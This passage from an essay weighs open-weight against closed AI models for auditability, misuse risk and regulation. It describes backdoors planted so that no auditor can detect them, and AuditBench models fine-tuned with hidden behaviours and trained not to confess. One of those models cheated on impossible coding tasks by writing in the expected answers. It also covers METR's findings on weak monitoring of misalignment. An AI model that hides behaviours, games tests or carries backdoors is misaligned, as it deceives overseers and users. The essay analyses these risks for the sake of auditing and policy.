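Developers could instead train a model inside a protected part of a chip, which signs a record of the code, the data and the resulting weights. Users would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have so far made this work only for small models and fine-tuning. This method still strengthens the case for full openness, because the public can compare the signed record with the code, data and weights only if the developer has published them.

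A backdoor could escape detection even in a fully open model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor, so that a customer who changes the last digits of the amount requested always gets the loan. The paper proves that, for certain simple kinds of model, no one with realistic computing power could tell the backdoored version from one without a backdoor, even with the full weights and training data.

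The proof rests on standard cryptographic assumptions and does not cover today's language models. It rules out any general promise that enough access will expose every backdoor, but it is not evidence that any particular public model has one. It also helps explain why exact replay is worth the expense. In the constructions that defeat an auditor with full access, the developer hides the backdoor by tampering with the random numbers used for training. Publishing the seed should make this tampering difficult, so an auditor may learn more from replaying the training than from inspecting the weights.

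### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested whether white-box access helps auditors find hidden behaviour in practice. They made 56 altered versions of Llama 3.3 70B, one of Meta's open-weight models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions or a habit of giving Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise. To implant a behaviour, they fine-tuned the model either on conversations that demonstrated it or on invented documents that described it. They then trained each version not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

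The auditor was also an AI, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model, with or without an extra tool, and then made up to ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The team ran the audit 16 times for each model and tool, and counted a run as a success if any guess was right.

The investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with chat alone and in 58.0 per cent with the best tool. With that tool, another model wrote varied opening passages, and the model under audit continued them as raw text, without the formatting that normally marks a conversation between a user and an assistant. Without that formatting, a model may reveal things that it has learned to conceal as an assistant. Two similar tools also passed 50 per cent. One supplied the first words of the model's answer, and the other had the model write the user's side of the conversation. Sheshadri and colleagues class all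 three as black-box tools because they don't involve the model's internal computations.

The five white-box tools read or altered those computations. Their average effect depended heavily on how the team had trained the model.

| How the team implanted the behaviour | Training against confession | Success with white-box tools, compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents describing it | Weaker | Rose from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent |
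| Conversations showing it | Weaker | Stayed at about 34 per cent |
| Documents describing it | Stronger | Fell by 3.5 percentage points |
| Conversations showing it | Stronger | Fell by 3.8 percentage points |

One white-box tool, meant to push the model towards honesty, cut the investigator's overall success to 22.3 per cent. The models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on them. In one case, another tool, which breaks internal activity down into recognisable topics, helped the investigator spot a model's bias against AI regulation in eight of 16 runs, compared with one by chat. But two of the black-box tools raised that to 15.

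Casper and colleagues were right that weights permit more kinds of checks, but in this experiment the extra checks mostly didn't find more faults. This was partly because of the investigator, Haiku 4.5, a small model well behind Anthropic's best. One model it examined cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected answers. A white-box tool detected activity related to programming contests, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable investigators may make better use of the same tools.

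The experiment has other limits. The team implanted the behaviours by narrow fine-tuning, which leaves clear traces inside a model, so these faults may have been easier to find than ones that develop during ordinary training. The main results also come from a single base model. Several of the team work at Anthropic, which keeps its own models closed, but the team published the models and tools from this experiment, so anyone who distrusts the result can repeat it.

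AuditBench does not show that auditors can do without weights. The team could implant the behaviours only because Meta had let people download and modify Llama. The three best tools also require control over the exact text that goes into a model, including its formatting. Anyone who runs a model on their own hardware has this control, but a closed service may not offer it. *The Use of Open Models in Research*, from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, reports that closed models' interfaces generally give very limited access for fine-tuning and studying internals. An outsider who can only chat with a closed model is therefore closer to the 35.5 per cent than to the 58.0. A company could narrow the gap by letting auditors send raw text, without publishing anything.

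### What openness still lets outsiders check

Advocates can fairly reply that the alternative to an open model is usually a closed one, not a well-audited piece of software, and that users of a closed model have to take far more on trust. Zingg and colleagues largely agree. Users of a closed model can't even be certain that the company is serving the model it advertises. Someone who runs published weights can check that nobody has tampered with her copy by comparing its digital fingerprint with the original's.

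A fully open model allows several more checks. The code that prepares the data and runs the training is ordinary software, so the "many eyes" argument applies to it as it does to any other program. This is useful in practice, because researchers have found malicious code in the loading scripts of some models on Hugging Face. Outsiders can retrain part of a model as a rough check on the developer's account. They can also search the training data for test questions, though the work with Olmo 3 suggests a search for exact copies would miss paraphrased ones.

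These checks benefit users of closed models too. Zingg and colleagues say that researchers learned much of what they know about the weaknesses of language models by studying open-weight models, and then applied those findings to closed ones.

Some advocates also argue that a developer who publishes everything will behave better for fear of being caught. Zingg and colleagues doubt that this fear deters much when detection is unlikely. They are probably right about backdoors, which a competent attacker can hide in a handful of documents. They are less convincing about cruder kinds of dishonesty. A developer who copies test questions into the published training data leaves evidence that anyone can find with a text search, and one who removes them from the published version has to lie about the data as well as the score.

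## Misuse risk, responsibility and audits without public release

Publishing a model's weights gives the same files to people who want to examine the model and people who want to do harm with it. The developer cannot then recall the weights, monitor how people use them or stop people from removing the safeguards. A company with a closed model can still ban an abusive user or tighten a filter. Critics who raise the misuse objection argue that, for sufficiently dangerous models, the risk from this loss of control outweighs the value of outside scrutiny, especially if auditors can examine a model without its public release.

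### Amodei's position

Anthropic published a response to the July letter in which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a fairly mild version of the objection. Some people had accused the company of wanting to ban open-weight models to protect its business. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has, and he thinks it doesn't matter whether that government publishes the weights. His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems. He thinks open-weight models may carry more of this second kind of risk than closed ones. But he says that stopping American businesses from using open-weight models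 wouldn't reduce that risk, because the people he worries about are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

Amodei wants mandatory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He disputes the letter's claims that open weights always make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily favours defenders over attackers. He thinks the reverse is at least as likely. His example is biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years even in the best case. He wants rigorous testing to settle such questions.

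Anthropic sells closed models and gains if customers see open ones as risky, though the rule Amodei proposes would also apply to his own company. A bigger problem is that a test can show what a model can do, but much less about whether attackers or defenders will gain more from it, since that depends on how quickly everyone else responds. Amodei also doesn't say what should happen when a model fails a test. A company with a closed model could add filters and monitoring and try again, but the developer of an open model might have to keep the weights private. A testing rule could therefore become, in practice, a ban on the most capable open models.

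### The gap in cyber capability

How urgent the objection is depends partly on how soon open models can match the best closed ones. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated this lag for cyberattacks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. It put the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

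The institute used two kinds of test. In the first, models attempted 70 short tasks in skills such as finding vulnerabilities and breaking cryptography, with five attempts at each. The easiest tasks would suit a data analyst with no security training, and the hardest usually need an expert. As in CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. The second test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. The two ends of the estimate come from these two different tests, so the range is not a margin of error.

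AISI trusts the short tasks more because it has many of them and only a few simulated networks. The networks also have no active defenders, so the results don't show that GLM-5.2 could break into a well-protected company. But the testers made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, and safeguards barely hindered their work. The testers declined to predict whether open models would soon match the large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

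Z.ai's next model came close within a month. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported in August that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Among the models Z.ai compared, only those two scored higher than GLM-5.3 on a test of developing working attacks.

### Counting only the added risk

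Advocates of release reply that critics should count only the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do without it. They argue that withholding a model protects nobody if it offers only what people can get cheaply elsewhere.

This is a sensible way to count, but the result depends heavily on which models are compared. GLM-5.2 matched closed models that were already on sale, but those had filters and monitoring, so anyone planning an attack would have found them a poor substitute. Earlier open-weight models are a fairer baseline. Even with that baseline, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that small increases in risk can add up to a large one over successive releases, although each release looks acceptable by itself.

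Another reply is that defenders need capable models too. Axios reported that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models after leading American models refused to help. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. Attackers also use open tools. In the same week, researchers at Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

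The defenders' case is strongest for software, where someone who finds a flaw can often fix it, and much weaker for Amodei's example of a virus. A company can also give defenders early access to a closed model, so publication mainly helps defenders whom no company has vetted or whose legitimate work a company's filters block. The Hugging Face investigation suggests that filters do block some defenders' legitimate work.

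### The release of GLM-5.3

Developers can also test a model and reduce its risks before publishing it. Z.ai announced on 14 August that it would hold back the GLM-5.3 weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. It first let selected security partners use the model in controlled settings. It then widened access and opened its programming interface, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations, according to Tse and colleagues. Z.ai admitted that it would have no control over how people used the model once the weights were public.

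The two-week delay gave Z.ai's partners some time to find and fix flaws before attackers had the model. But that is very little time for organisations that are slow to install fixes, and AISI had called even a gap of several months a short window for defenders to prepare.

In November Z.ai and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published the framework by Tse and colleagues. They agree with supporters of open models that outsiders can audit such a model for bugs, biases and gaps between what its developer claims and how it behaves, and with critics that nobody can reverse the release. They conclude that a developer should judge a model by the worst that a well-resourced group could do with it after modifying it. By that standard, a capability that is tolerable behind a company's interface may be too dangerous to publish.

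The framework sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. Developers can publish the full weights of a green model, but should release a yellow one in stages or only to vetted users, and suspend the release of a red one. If a model turns out to be red after release, the developer can do little, and hosting platforms and others have to respond. Tse and colleagues also recommend filtering hazardous material out of the training data, because no one can reactivate a capability that a model never learned. They consider this one of the most durable defences available, though not a complete one.

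The support of Z.ai, a leading open-weight developer, gives the framework some value. But the framework leaves the decision to developers and uses Z.ai's own release as its example of a careful one. RAND found that most open-weight model families met none of its four evaluation standards, which suggests that many developers won't do such testing unless someone makes them. The framework is also more cautious than the July letter about the benefits of scrutiny, which it says are not automatic because outsiders also need the skills and coordination to act on what they find.

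### Auditing closed models from the inside

If auditors could learn as much about a closed model as about an open one, the misuse objection would be much harder to answer. To make that possible, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving auditors secure access to a model's internals and training process, and to the company's allocation of computing power, governance records and staff. Publishing the weights gives access only to the internals. Outsiders also learn nothing from it about systems that a company uses internally and never releases, some of which may be the most dangerous.

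Most outside assessments still fall far short of this. Brundage and colleagues reported in January 2026 that assessors mostly relied on public information and products that anyone could use. Companies that gave assessors more access did so under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely saw, and these companies could influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication.

The paper proposes four levels of assurance. The first matches the best practice of the time, in which auditors take a lot of the company's information on trust. At the second, auditors see more non-public information and examine the company as a whole. The paper recommends this level as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and the third and fourth are not yet feasible. The best audits of closed models therefore still require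 some trust in the company.

Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that assess AI models, so they stand to gain from more auditing. But they have evidence that auditing leads to corrections. Government testers in Britain and the United States found safety problems in models before release, which the developers then addressed. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, by contrast, reported no correction.

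### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's dealings with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, are the clearest example of this in practice. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the section on misalignment (models pursuing aims their developer did not intend) for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

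Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples the company had withheld from the public version. Those examples led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Access to the model weights would not have helped public readers, because the evidence concerned how Anthropic monitors its models.

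Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. This makes this particular review more credible, but a company with a veto can still block a damaging review, and the public may never learn that anyone wrote it.

Anthropic had already announced better terms for future work. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that a METR team now has access similar to an employee's. The company says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the six evaluators' conclusions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can require them to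 redact certain sensitive findings.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help rival developers. METR was allowed to disclose that these redactions had been made, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

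In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but disagreed about an early warning threshold, which it thought the models might already have crossed.

Readers can't weigh that evidence for themselves, which matters because METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether powerful AI systems might undermine human control, and Cotra (2026) had argued in September, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that nobody can develop safety standards from judgements whose basis is hidden. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, similarly says repeatable tests matter alongside access. Open weights have a clear advantage here, because outsiders who distrust CAISI can rerun part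 of its assessment of GLM-5.2 but can't rerun METR's assessment of Anthropic.

METR also depends on the companies it assesses. It says on its website that AI companies have given it access to their models and free use of them. It has also acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre which also hosts some of them. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

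Gyges is right that METR lacks authority, since it can report a fault but cannot make Anthropic fix it. The charge that METR lacks independence is harder to judge. METR's criticisms in October and November don't read like the work of a captive auditor, but an evaluator who needs a company's permission to continue always has some reason to hold back criticism. Brundage and colleagues suggest protections including disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between companies and auditors, and a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

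### Who answers for a model after release

With a closed model, it is at least clear who should fix a fault, because the company runs the only public version and can change it for everyone. Once people have modified an open model and passed it on, several parties may share the blame. Tse and colleagues say it is not yet settled who is responsible when someone modifies an open model for harmful purposes.

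The original developer is the easiest party to identify. A regulator can require it to test a model before release and publish a correction afterwards, but the developer can't repair copies that other people hold. Whoever made the harmful change seems more to blame, but may be anonymous or abroad. Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face can take a model down, though copies may survive elsewhere. People also often upload modified versions without the original licence's restrictions.

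Most of these problems arise after release, so the developer's duties before release matter most. The law is the obvious way to impose those duties, and Europe and the United States have so far treated open models quite differently.

### European and American rules

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, partly exempts open models from its documentation rules. A developer that releases a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence, and publishes the model's weights and basic information about its design and use, is excused from preparing some of the technical documents that other developers must provide to regulators and to companies building on their models. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Muse Spark Open probably would not qualify for the exemption because of the restrictions in its licence.

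This is a slightly odd bargain for transparency, because weights don't contain most of what the documents would describe. But the exemption doesn't cover models that pose "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable general-purpose models. Their developers have to evaluate them, test them against attacks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity, even if the licence is open. As Tse and colleagues explain, someone who changes a model enough to significantly alter its capabilities or systemic risk becomes its provider under the EU's rules. This partly settles who is responsible, at least when regulators can find the person. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models with fines.

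The American government has set up a voluntary AI safety review, but little about it is public. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) wrote in August that the review apparently excludes open-weight models, partly because Nvidia and other companies had campaigned against restrictions on them. CAISI can still test these models after release, as it did with GLM-5.2, but by then it is too late to keep the weights private.

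MacCarthy opposes a general ban on open models, but wants developers to face the same risk assessments whether or not they publish their weights. He points to Meta, whose closed Muse Spark 1.1 got into an outside company's systems during a security test. Meta was planning to publish the weights of version 1.2, and he sees no reason why that should exempt the newer model from the same tests.

MacCarthy would also outlaw models that fail. The usual objection is that criminals would download them anyway. He answers that most people get weights from a few platforms and run large models on rented servers, and that American law can reach many of these businesses. A ban would therefore make a dangerous model harder to get and run. It would do little about copies abroad, and for those he looks to cooperation with China. The exclusion of open models may not last. A day after his article appeared,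 Axios reported that the Trump administration seemed to be considering ways to regulate open models as they caught up with closed ones.
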